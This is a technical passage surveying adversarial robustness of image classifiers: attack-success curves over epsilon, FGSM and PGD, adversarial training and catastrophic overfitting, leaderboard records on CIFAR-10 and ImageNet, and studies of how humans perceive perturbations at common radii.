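The curve of accuracy against ε starts at the clean accuracy, the accuracy on unchanged images. Its height at ε is the share of images whose nearest misclassified point is more than ε away. The area under the curve is the average distance to the nearest error, if images the model already gets wrong count as distance zero. So the two common measures of robustness come from the same curve: worst-case accuracy within a budget is its height at that budget, and average distance to an error is the area under it.

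A measured curve doesn't have to behave this way, because an attack usually starts afresh at each radius and may do worse in the larger ball. FGSM shows this on the earlier two-coordinate loss, $-(\delta_1 - 0.3)^2 - 4(\delta_2 - 0.03)^2$, which is −0.0936 at the start:

| ε | FGSM ends at | Loss there | Best loss in the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | (0.05, 0.05) | −0.0641 | −0.0625 |
| 0.10 | (0.10, 0.10) | −0.0596 | −0.0400 |
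| 0.20 | (0.20, 0.20) | −0.1256 | −0.0100 |
| 0.30 | (0.30, 0.30) | −0.2916 | 0 |

At ε = 0.20, FGSM leaves the loss below its starting value, even though the maximum loss in the ball has increased. Five PGD steps of size ε/4 reach a loss of −0.0116 at the same radius.

If α and $N$ stay fixed while ε grows, PGD eventually can't reach the edge of the ball, and its success curve flattens. Masked gradients also flatten the curve, as with the MNIST model that L2 PGD could not break at a radius of 4.5.

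An evaluator can repair part of this by counting any image broken at 4/255 as broken at 8/255 too, even if the attack at 8/255 fails. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, 2020) builds such curves with a binary search on ε, using 20 iterations at each radius for white-box attacks. A binary search tries a smaller radius after a success and a larger one after a failure. It relies on the attack succeeding at every radius above the smallest one that works, so it can return the wrong radius if the attack is unreliable.

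### The linear case

For a linear classifier, we can write the whole curve down. Let the score be $w \cdot x + b$, let the label $y$ be +1 or −1, and call $m = y(w \cdot x + b)$ the margin, which is positive when the classifier is right. The worst L-infinity perturbation moves every input by ε against the label, so it lowers the margin by

$$\epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i| = \epsilon \|w\|_1$$

If we ignore the pixel range, the attacked image is still classified correctly exactly when $m > \epsilon\|w\|_1$. Its critical radius is $m/\|w\|_1$, and robust accuracy at $\epsilon$ is the share of images whose critical radius exceeds $\epsilon$.

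If the typical size of the weights stays the same, $\|w\|_1$ grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Random noise of the same size as the worst perturbation shifts the score far less, because most of its effects cancel. In the earlier example of a CIFAR-10 image with weights of ±0.1 and ε = 8/255, random changes of ±ε shift the score by only about 0.17, compared with 9.6 for the worst perturbation. For a 224 × 224 colour image, random changes shift it by about 1.2 and the worst perturbation by about 472.

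A classifier becomes fragile when it relies on many inputs that are each weakly correlated with the class. Adding inputs does not by itself make it fragile, since the margin is also a sum over inputs. Suppose each of 100 inputs averages +0.02 for one class and −0.02 for the other, with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.1. Their mean has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right class 97.7% of the time. An attacker with ε = 0.04 can shift every input by 0.04 toward the wrong class, which reduces accuracy to 2.3%. With 400 such inputs, accuracy is above 99.9% without the attack and below 0.1% with it.

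We can add one input that is +0.5 or −0.5 and matches the class 90% of the time. A classifier that uses only this input is right 90% of the time, with or without the attack. Its clean accuracy is 7.7 points lower than that of the average of 100 weak inputs, but it is far more robust. This invented example shows how clean accuracy and accuracy under attack can conflict.

For a deep network, the same expression describes the start of the attack. The linearised loss can rise by at most $\epsilon\|g\|_1$ from the original image, where $g$ is the gradient. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, extend this to any point $x + \delta$ in the ball:

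$$c = \epsilon \|g\|_1 - \delta \cdot g$$

The value $c$ is the further increase in loss that the linear approximation predicts within the ball. It is zero when the gradient is zero, or when every coordinate with a nonzero gradient entry is already at its limit in the direction of that entry's sign. In the two-coordinate example with ε = 0.1, it is 0.0112 at (0.10, 0.04) and zero at the best allowed point, (0.10, 0.03). On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, Wang and colleagues sorted the results of a 10-step attack by $c$ and found that groups with smaller values had lower accuracy and higher loss. This makes $c$ a useful check on convergence, but a value of zero means only that no first-order gain remains, and the loss may be higher elsewhere in the ball.

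### The customary radii

| Dataset | Norm | Usual ε |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L-infinity | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | L-infinity | 8/255 |
| ImageNet | L-infinity | 4/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet | L2 | 3 |

Mądry and colleagues trained their networks at 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and later papers kept those values to make results comparable. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls 8/255 the standard budget for CIFAR-10. Public leaderboards have since reinforced this convention. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists four RobustBench tracks: 8/255 on both CIFAR datasets, 4/255 on ImageNet, and an L2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. A few models on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard used 0.031 instead of 8/255.

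On MNIST, where the radius is 0.3, rounding every pixel to black or white before classification is an easy defence. The attack leaves ink at about 0.7 or more and paper at about 0.3 or less, so rounding undoes nearly all of it. Rounding would destroy most of a colour photograph, because its values are spread across the whole range.

The L2 radii of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on ImageNet allow similar changes per value. A 224 × 224 image has 49 times as many values as a 32 × 32 one, so changing every value by the same amount produces an L2 length seven times as large, and 0.5 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to 3.5 on ImageNet. Spread evenly, a length of 3 on ImageNet is about 2.0 brightness steps per value, slightly less than the 2.3 on CIFAR-10. Both are well below the 8 steps that the L-infinity attacker may apply to every value on CIFAR-10, so Bunzel treats L2 at 0.5 as the weaker threat.

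All these radii are larger than an attack usually needs to fool an undefended network. Doldo and colleagues needed a median of three PGD steps of 1/255 to fool an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, so a change of 3/255 was enough for at least half of the images on which the attack succeeded.

### The same models at two radii

Yang and colleagues attacked several adversarially trained networks at a customary radius and at twice that radius. These are the robust accuracies under ordinary 7-step PGD with a tuned step size:

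| Dataset and network | Smaller ε | Larger ε |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, at 8/255 and 16/255 | | |
| ResNet-18, Engstrom and colleagues | 43.23% | 14.19% |
| PreActResNet-18, Wong and colleagues | 47.45% | 13.32% |
| ResNet-18, Addepalli and colleagues | 57.06% | 25.57% |
| WideResNet-28, Ding and colleagues | 52.64% | 37.53% |
| ImageNet, at 4/255 and 8/255 | | |
| WideResNet-50, Salman and colleagues | 42.02% | 19.35% |
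| ResNet-18, Salman and colleagues | 30.08% | 12.88% |
| ResNet-50, Wong and colleagues | 29.0% | 11.77% |

Doubling ε removes more than half of the remaining accuracy in every row except Ding's. It also changes which CIFAR-10 model ranks first, from the Addepalli network at 8/255 to the Ding network at 16/255.

Some of that lead probably isn't real, because seven steps of PGD are a weak test. The leaderboard lists Ding and colleagues' network at 41.44% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, 11 points below the 7-step PGD result. For the Wong network on CIFAR-10, the gap is only 4 points. If PGD misses that many adversarial examples on the Ding network at the smaller radius, there is little reason to trust the 37.53% it measured at the larger one.

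Mądry and colleagues plotted accuracy against ε for their own networks. Below the training radius, accuracy was at least as high as at that radius, as expected. Beyond it, accuracy declined smoothly on CIFAR-10 but dropped sharply on MNIST just past 0.3. They suspect the MNIST drop comes from the network's first-layer threshold filters, which stop shielding black pixels once ε exceeds 0.3. A test at 0.3 alone would not have revealed that the network had learned the training radius itself.

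### PGD inside the training loop

Adversarial training makes the attack part of the training objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y) \right]$$

The expectation is an average over training images, and θ stands for the network's weights. Training repeats four operations:

1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
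2. Run PGD on each image against the network's current weights.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the changed images, still with the correct labels.
4. Update the weights to lower that loss.

As a shortcut, the third operation holds the perturbation δ fixed when computing the gradient with respect to the weights θ, even though the worst perturbation depends on θ. Under Danskin's theorem, this gives the correct gradient because, at a maximum, no small allowed change in δ raises the loss to first order. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, and neither holds for real networks with PGD. Mądry and colleagues rely on it anyway because the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

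For the linear two-class model, the inner problem has an exact answer, and the training loss becomes

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(m - \epsilon \|w\|_1)}\right)$$

Training now has to earn a margin larger than $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, which makes weight on many weakly informative inputs expensive.

Adversarial training with seven PGD steps takes eight forward and backward passes per update instead of one. How well PGD must solve the inner problem depends on the stage of training. Wang and colleagues replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and the final network was more robust than with PGD throughout. Among the PGD settings they tried, steps of ε/2 or ε/4 gave the best networks, and increasing the number of ε/6 steps from 10 to 40 made little difference.

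### What training against PGD achieved on CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues used a simple network and a wide one with ten times as many filters per layer. They trained separate versions of each on ordinary images, FGSM examples and PGD examples. All attacks used ε = 8/255.

| Network and test | Standard training | FGSM training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, unchanged images | 95.2% | 90.3% | 87.3% |
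| Wide, FGSM | 32.7% | 95.1% | 56.1% |
| Wide, PGD | 3.5% | 0.0% | 45.8% |
| Simple, unchanged images | 92.7% | 87.4% | 79.4% |
| Simple, FGSM | 27.5% | 90.9% | 51.7% |
| Simple, PGD | 0.8% | 0.0% | 43.7% |

PGD training raised the wide network's accuracy under PGD from 3.5% to 45.8%, but lowered its accuracy on unchanged images by 7.9 points. The simple network had a similar gain under PGD, but its accuracy on unchanged images fell by 13.3 points. On MNIST, the best network's accuracy on unchanged images fell by only 0.4 points, from 99.2% to 98.8%.

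A network that is too small may learn nothing from PGD examples. The smallest MNIST network, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, predicted the same class for every image after this training, although ordinary training made it accurate. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to the decision boundary, which has to be more complicated to separate whole balls around the images instead of single points.

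Another limit is that the wide network's resistance to PGD on its training images did not carry over to new ones. The network had enough capacity to resist the attack in training, where its average cross-entropy on PGD examples was 0.0218, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 98% for the correct class. On test images under PGD, it got fewer than half right.

Later work calls a related effect *robust overfitting*. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes how robust accuracy on test images peaks just after the first cut in the learning rate, then falls as training continues. The usual remedy is to keep the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on a separate set of validation images.

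The training radius matters as much as the training method. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), CIFAR-10 networks trained with 10-step PGD and tested with AutoAttack at the same radius had accuracies of 46.95% at 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. The accuracy at 16/255 is well above the 14.19% that the Engstrom network scored in Yang and colleagues' test, even though AutoAttack is the stronger attack. The accuracy at 32/255 is barely above the 10% that a classifier would score by always giving the same answer.

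### The cost in clean accuracy

Bunzel compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. Against the best ordinary classifier on each dataset, the average loss of clean accuracy ranged from 7.7 to 29.5 points, but that comparison also charges adversarial training for older and smaller architectures. Matching the architecture is fairer:

| Track | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Clean accuracy lost, same architecture |
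|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.5 points |

The last column uses only the 90 models for which Bunzel found the accuracy of exactly the same architecture, while the two averages cover all the models in each track. The CIFAR-10 figure of 7.9 points happens to equal the drop in clean accuracy that Mądry and colleagues measured on their wide network. The CIFAR-100 estimate is based on ten models.

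These gaps may understate how much accuracy adversarial training loses on CIFAR. Many of the robust models trained on millions of additional images, while the reference figures come from standard training recipes. An ordinary classifier trained on the same extra images would probably also be more accurate.

### Why training on one-step attacks collapses

FGSM training takes several times less compute than PGD training, but the FGSM-trained wide network in the table above scores 0% on PGD images. It scores 95.1% on FGSM images, which is higher than its 90.3% on unchanged ones. A true worst-case attack could never raise accuracy, because the unchanged image is itself in the ball. The network has learned to recognise FGSM's perturbations, which carry information about the label because the attack uses the label to compute them.

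When ε is small, the loss is nearly linear within the ball, so FGSM finds almost the same perturbation as PGD. The error of FGSM's linear approximation grows roughly with ε². When ε is large, training on FGSM examples can curve the loss surface so that FGSM's single step lands at a point where the loss is low, which reduces the training loss.

The change can be sudden. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255 and watched its accuracy under 10-step PGD fall from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. The failure is known as *catastrophic overfitting*. It came between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs. Pan also saved the weights every 100 batches, and most of the damage happened between two successive checkpoints:

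| | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unchanged images | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under 10-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

Once the FGSM direction is unrelated to the PGD direction, the network is in effect training on clean images, which explains why its clean accuracy rises. A weak multi-step test would also miss the collapse, since measured accuracy rose to 86% under three steps of 2/255.

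Pan explains why training doesn't recover. A running average of the weights kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD throughout the collapse. On the straight line from this average to the collapsed weights, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while robust accuracy fell by 69–77% in relative terms. Minimising the training loss therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back towards the robust average.

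Several repairs keep the single step and change what surrounds it:

- A random starting point makes the training perturbations more varied, so the network can't specialise in one narrow pattern.
- Gradient alignment adds a penalty when the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random nearby point differ in direction. This keeps the loss close to linear, which is the condition under which one step works.
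- N-FGSM starts from stronger random noise.

With the first two repairs, small networks reach 43.21% and 43.93% robust accuracy on the RobustBench leaderboard, about the same as the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' much larger network. The small networks have lower clean accuracy, at 83.34% and 79.84%, compared with 87.14% for the larger one.

The repairs have limits of their own. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* gives these AutoAttack results on CIFAR-100:

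| Training method | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 22.68% | 14.57% | 10.30% | 0.00% |
| N-AAER | 22.93% | 14.73% | 10.35% | 3.46% |
| 10-step PGD | 23.78% | 15.61% | 10.93% | 4.13% |

N-FGSM stays within about a point of PGD training up to 16/255 but collapses at 32/255. N-AAER, the method the thesis proposes, penalizes training examples whose loss falls after the attack step, an early sign that the step has stopped working. It does not collapse at 32/255, though it remains slightly behind PGD training.

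Pan's repair acts on the weights instead. Each epoch, it measures accuracy under 10-step PGD on validation images and resets the weights to their running average if accuracy has dropped by more than a threshold. Pan combined the reset with a one-step method that also penalises differences between the logits of the clean and the attacked image. Adding the reset reduced the share of CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed from half to zero, and AutoAttack accuracy with the reset averaged 50.45% over four runs. On CIFAR-100, AutoAttack accuracy was 27.15%, which is 0.25 points above the multi-step reference, with about half the computation.

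The reset did not fix plain FGSM training, where the running average eventually drifts too. This weakens Pan's general explanation, because most of the detailed measurements come from plain FGSM training. The practical result is better supported, although the figures for competing methods come from an existing benchmark rather than new runs.

### The best robust accuracies

An April 2026 copy of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard lists 73.71% as the best known robust accuracy at an epsilon of 8/255. The network, from Bartoldson and colleagues, classifies 93.68% of unchanged images correctly, so an attacker can still make it misclassify about one in five of the images it gets right. An ordinary network on the same list classifies 94.78% of unchanged images correctly but has 0.0% robust accuracy.

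| Year on the leaderboard | Network | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 (Mądry and colleagues) | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | Yes | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Yes | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

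Progress has slowed. The record rose by almost 22 points from 2018 to 2020 but by only about 8 over the next four years, and nothing from 2025 or early 2026 had passed the 2024 entry on this list.

Larger networks and more images account for much of the rise. One 2021 method with 100 million synthetic images reached 58.50% on a PreActResNet-18, 63.38% on a WideResNet-28-10 and 66.10% on a WideResNet-70-16. Image quality also seems to matter, since a 2023 method with a better image generator reached 67.31% on the WideResNet-28-10 with only 20 million images. This fits the gap between training and test results in Mądry and colleagues' wide network, because more varied images are the obvious way to make resistance carry over to new images.

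Some papers still give a higher record, 75.28%. It belongs to *MeanSparse* (2024), which inserts an operation into a trained network that replaces feature values close to their mean with the mean itself. Bunzel calls it the most robust model on CIFAR-10. RobustBench has since lowered the figure to 73.10%, after an attack that used a substitute gradient for the inserted operation. The network that MeanSparse started from has 73.71%, so the apparent gain has gone. The same happened to two other MeanSparse entries:

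| Starting network | Without MeanSparse | With it, AutoAttack | With it, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

The paper had included its own adaptive attack, which penalised changes to the features that the operation affects. That attack was stronger than 50-step PGD, but MeanSparse still had a clear advantage under it. The inserted operation is flat around the mean, so it blocks gradients much as rounding does. The 42.66% in the last row is also the best known result on RobustBench for CIFAR-100 at 8/255.

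For ImageNet at 4/255, *MeanSparse* reports robust accuracy of 59.56% for the earlier record under RobustBench's rules and 59.64% for its own first version, a negligible difference. Wang (2024) trained a far larger network on web-scale data and, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reports L-infinity accuracy 11.4 points above the previous record, or about 71%. The 30 ImageNet models in Bunzel's survey average 46.69%.

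## What a given epsilon looks like to people

A classifier that changes its answer within an 8/255 ball has made a mistake only if people would still give the changed picture its original label. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) points out that the definition of an adversarial example requires the model to make a mistake but doesn't require the change to be invisible. As ε grows, people usually notice the change well before they would label the picture differently.

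### Epsilon in decibels and distances

Engineers often measure damage to an image by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. A higher value means less damage. For pixel values between 0 and 1,

$$\text{PSNR} = -10 \log_{10}\left(\frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{d}\right)$$

If every one of an image's $d$ pixel values changes by ε, the mean squared change is ε², so the PSNR is $-20\log_{10}\epsilon$ and the L2 length of the perturbation is $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$.

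| ε | PSNR | L2 length, CIFAR-10 image | L2 length, 224 × 224 colour image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 42.1 dB | 0.43 | 3.0 |
| 4/255 | 36.1 dB | 0.87 | 6.1 |
| 8/255 | 30.1 dB | 1.74 | 12.2 |
| 16/255 | 24.0 dB | 3.48 | 24.3 |
| 32/255 | 18.0 dB | 6.96 | 48.7 |

Each doubling of ε lowers the PSNR by 6 dB. The table gives the lowest PSNR possible in each L-infinity ball, and PGD gets close to it. In the seven-step signed attack that Yang and colleagues measured, 86.9% of the coordinates moved by the full ε, so the PSNR was at most 0.6 dB above the value in the table. An L2 perturbation of length 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image gives about 41 dB however the attack spreads it across the image, because PSNR depends only on the L2 length.

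PSNR measures the size of a change but not its pattern. Raising every pixel value by 8/255 makes a picture slightly brighter, which few people would notice. Raising a random half of the values and lowering the rest by the same amount gives the same PSNR but adds grain.

### Smooth areas, texture and dark regions

Neighbouring pixels in a clear sky may differ by only one or two brightness steps. If an attack at 8/255 raises one pixel by 8 steps and lowers the next by 8, it adds a difference of 16 steps where there was almost none. In fur or grass, neighbouring pixels may already differ by 50 steps, so another 16 is much harder to see. Strong contrast hides weaker contrast near it, an effect vision scientists call *masking*. An L-infinity ball allows the same maximum change per pixel in the sky as in the fur, and signed steps tend to push pixels in both places to that limit.

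A small ε can look larger in dark regions of an image, partly because of how screens convert stored values into light. Under the common sRGB standard, going from 20 to 28 raises a pixel's light output by about 66%, while going from 200 to 208 raises it by about 9%. Elsayed and colleagues noticed informally that their attacks took advantage of dark regions.

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) argues that the number of changed pixels also affects what people see. It calls L-infinity a reasonable but arbitrary choice and traces it to Goodfellow and colleagues' idea that digital sensors don't register changes below a certain size, a rationale that applies more to cameras than to human vision.

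In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six US election security experts looked at physical adversarial examples and voted on the largest noise that still seemed imperceptible. They accepted 16/255 in L-infinity, 2 in L2 and 20 in L1. They accepted 64/255 for an attack that also restricted the number of changed pixels, which is some evidence that people tolerate larger changes when fewer pixels change. These limits come from a majority vote on one kind of image, so they are probably too generous for a face or a sky.

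### When people notice the change

At 4/255, viewers have trouble finding the attacked image even with the original next to it. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) showed 26 volunteers 30 pairs of face photographs at each radius and asked whether the first photograph had been changed, the second had, or the two were the same. The paper reports performance at chance level for 4/255 and 60.8% correct answers for 8/255. It describes the second result as close to the threshold of detection. However, "the same" was always a wrong answer, and people who saw no difference could choose it, so the score suggests that they saw the change in many of the pairs.

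Redgrave and Czajka (2025) found much the same pattern in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*. People almost always missed the smallest perturbations but detected larger ones, apparently at 4/255 and 8/255, with some consistency.

Detection is harder without the original for comparison. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which attacks models that process both images and text, showed people 25 attacked and 25 clean images in random order and asked them to label each one. They labelled 42% of the attacked images as perturbed at ε = 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. Someone guessing at random would label half of them as perturbed, so we can infer little from these rates about how well people distinguish attacked images from clean ones without knowing how often they labelled clean images as perturbed.

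A second test in the same paper compared four attacks, all at 16/255. Ten participants saw 40 images, ten from each attack, and picked the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the remaining two. Because everyone had to choose exactly half of the images, these percentages rank the attacks but don't measure how many images people would notice on their own. Still, one attack was much easier to see than the others at the same ε.

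### When people change their answer

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether attacks on networks could also mislead people who saw the images only briefly. They ran an iterated gradient attack on ten ImageNet networks at once, with an extra layer that blurred the outer parts of the image as the eye does. They chose a radius of 32/255 so that the changes would be noticeable on the screen. The 38 participants sat 61 cm from the screen and saw each image for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions. Ten high-contrast random patterns followed, to interrupt further processing. The participant then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

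People made more errors on the attacked images than on images with the same perturbation turned upside down. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an increase of 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). The upside-down perturbation adds the same amount of noise but no longer matches the picture, so noise alone doesn't explain the increase.

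Some of the errors might still occur because the perturbations cover up important details. To test this, Elsayed and colleagues showed images for which neither of the available answers was right, such as an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog", with ε = 40/255. Participants chose the class the attack targeted more than half the time in all three groups of classes, so the perturbation carried some information about that class. With no time limit, people generally still saw the original class. In a later untimed version with cats and dogs, the error rate was 13.5% on attacked images and 8.9% on the upside-down controls, so covered-up details may explain part of the original effect.

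Veerabadran and colleagues then used smaller radii and gave people as long as they wanted. About 390 people took part in each of three main experiments, at 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. In one experiment, both images in a pair came from the same photograph, for example of an omelette. The attack had pushed one image towards "cat", say, and the other towards "truck", and participants had to choose which looked more like a cat. At 2/255, they chose the image pushed towards the class they were asked about 52% of the time. A neural network that was not used in the attack chose that image in 85.3% of such pairs.

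The effect on people in that experiment grew with ε but stayed small. Across all four radii, they chose the attack's class about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. They made relatively few errors when classifying single attacked images, even at 16/255. The bias is interesting for theories of vision, but it takes hundreds of people to measure and does not make the original label wrong.

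*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* casts more doubt on any agreement between people and networks. In its experiments, agreement fell to near chance after the experimenters controlled for the choice of images, the answer options and the attack. Much of the remaining agreement seemed to come from guesses based on superficial features such as colour. Veerabadran and colleagues guard against some of this by asking both questions about the same pair of images, although a faint colour or texture cue could still guide the choice.

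Larger changes can alter the answer completely. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, recruited 399 people online and asked each to classify 25 images. Separate groups saw the originals, adversarial examples meant to look unchanged, and images within a similar distance that the researchers had designed to mislead people as well as the network. These are the average shares of correct answers:

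| Dataset and size of change | Originals | Meant to look unchanged | Meant to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| MNIST, about 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |

For the L-infinity test, both attacks were PGD with an extra adjustment after each step. One adjustment raised the image's structural similarity to the original, and the other lowered it. Structural similarity compares local brightness, contrast and pattern. The direction of the change within the ball was therefore enough to lower people's accuracy from 79% to 36%. A team member made the misleading MNIST digits by hand in a photo editor.

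These CIFAR-10 radii are much larger than the usual ones, since 0.1 is more than three times 8/255 and an L2 length of 6 is twelve times 0.5. The experiment shows that a norm ball can contain pictures that people interpret differently, but it doesn't show that this happens often at 8/255.

### The largest radius that makes sense

The distance between images sets a first limit on ε. If two images of different classes are a distance $D$ apart and ε is at least $D/2$, the image halfway between them lies in both balls, and whatever label a classifier gives it will be wrong for at least one of the originals. No two images are more than 1 apart in L-infinity, so this applies to every such pair at ε = 0.5, where any image can also be turned uniform grey.

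Some pairs of images from different classes are close in L2 but far apart in L-infinity. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) compares an MNIST 7 and 9 that are 3.21 apart in L2 and 0.996 apart in L-infinity. No classifier can be robust on both images at an L2 radius above about 1.6, and at 3.21 the attacker can turn the 7 into the 9. The same pair limits robustness in L-infinity to a radius of almost 0.5.

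The real limit is lower, because a changed picture can look like another class without matching any image in the dataset. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for such pictures on MNIST. Their attack slightly rotates and shifts training images of other digits and finds the one closest to the original image. It then changes the original towards that image as far as ε allows, without using a classifier. They also made 50 examples by hand. Forty people classified the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them chose the same new digit.

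| L-infinity radius | Automatic attack | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Even at the usual MNIST radius, perturbations can turn about a quarter of the digits into other digits. A classifier that keeps its original answers on these altered images counts as robust in the standard test, but people would say its answers are wrong.

One defence was proven to be at least 87% accurate on MNIST at ε = 0.4. On the 100 automatically made images at that radius, it gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even when the picture has become a different digit.

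Adversarial training made this problem worse. On images that people gave a new label after a perturbation within ε = 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with the new label 33% of the time, and a network trained on PGD examples at that radius never did. The sample was small, but other robust models also did worse than the ordinary one, and networks trained at larger radii agreed with people less often. Even training at radii below 0.1 lowered agreement somewhat. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training images helped, but not enough to match an ordinary network when the training radius was large.

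*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) also studies large perturbations that leave the label the same. It notes that earlier comparisons of people with models had not measured how human answers vary with the size of such perturbations, so there is little data on where the limit lies for most kinds of picture.

Tramèr and colleagues cite cases where a perturbation of 16/255 or more can change what a colour image seems to show. At 16/255, a photograph of a cat can be made to look like a printed shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. At 32/255, a perturbation can move a CIFAR-10 image from one class towards another. This casts doubt on tests at that radius, because some answers counted as errors may be reasonable. In one such test, a PGD-trained network scored 11.48% on CIFAR-10.

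### Attacked CIFAR-10 images at 8/255

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, also found label changes at the usual radius of 8/255. AutoAttack fooled their record CIFAR-10 network on 2,629 of 10,000 test images at that radius. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified those attacked images and rated their confidence. The three people also classified the unattacked versions.

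The raters' average accuracy was about 25 percentage points lower on the attacked images than on the originals. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the correct class, or if one rater did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images, or 7.3% of the test set. Some no longer showed anything clearly. In 39% of the invalid cases, most raters made the same wrong prediction as the network, so the attack had in effect turned the image into a picture of a different object.

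If people got the other 7,371 images right, their average accuracy on the full test would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues had separately predicted, by extrapolating from hundreds of training runs, that robust accuracy would level off near 90% with unlimited computation. The agreement is suggestive, but the human figure comes from three people who worked on the project, and the other is a long extrapolation. If the ceiling is about 90%, a robust accuracy of 73.71% is about 16 points below it, compared with about 26 points below a ceiling of 100%.

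The result seems to conflict with that of Veerabadran and colleagues, whose participants rarely misclassified images even at 16/255. The difference in images probably explains much of the conflict. CIFAR-10 images have only 32 × 32 pixels, so a few changed details can matter more than in the other study's 256 × 256 photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues also tested only the quarter of the images on which the attack had succeeded.

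How a given epsilon affects people also depends on the attacked network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaziv and colleagues, which found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. A robust network doesn't respond to faint patterns, so an attacker has to change features that people also use. The share of invalid images at 8/255 may therefore rise as defences improve.

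Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the benchmark. Doing so raises their network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. But they looked for invalid images only among the network's errors, so removing those images could only raise its score. The attack also produces different images for each network, so a fair comparison would need people to check the attacked images for every network on a leaderboard.

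### The case against norm balls

A norm ball leaves out many changes that people hardly notice. Sharif and colleagues show two CIFAR-10 images that fool a network after a slight shift or rotation. The altered images look much like the originals to people, but they are at least 0.87 away in L-infinity and 15.83 in L2, far outside any ball researchers use.

The ball also includes changes to what an image shows, at the same distance as changes people can't see. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, using a change of L2 length 19. Random noise of that length was imperceptible. A model that ignores every change of length 19 must ignore the pineapple, but a radius small enough to exclude the pineapple also excludes the noise. Any dataset with small objects has this problem, because covering one up takes only a small L2 change.

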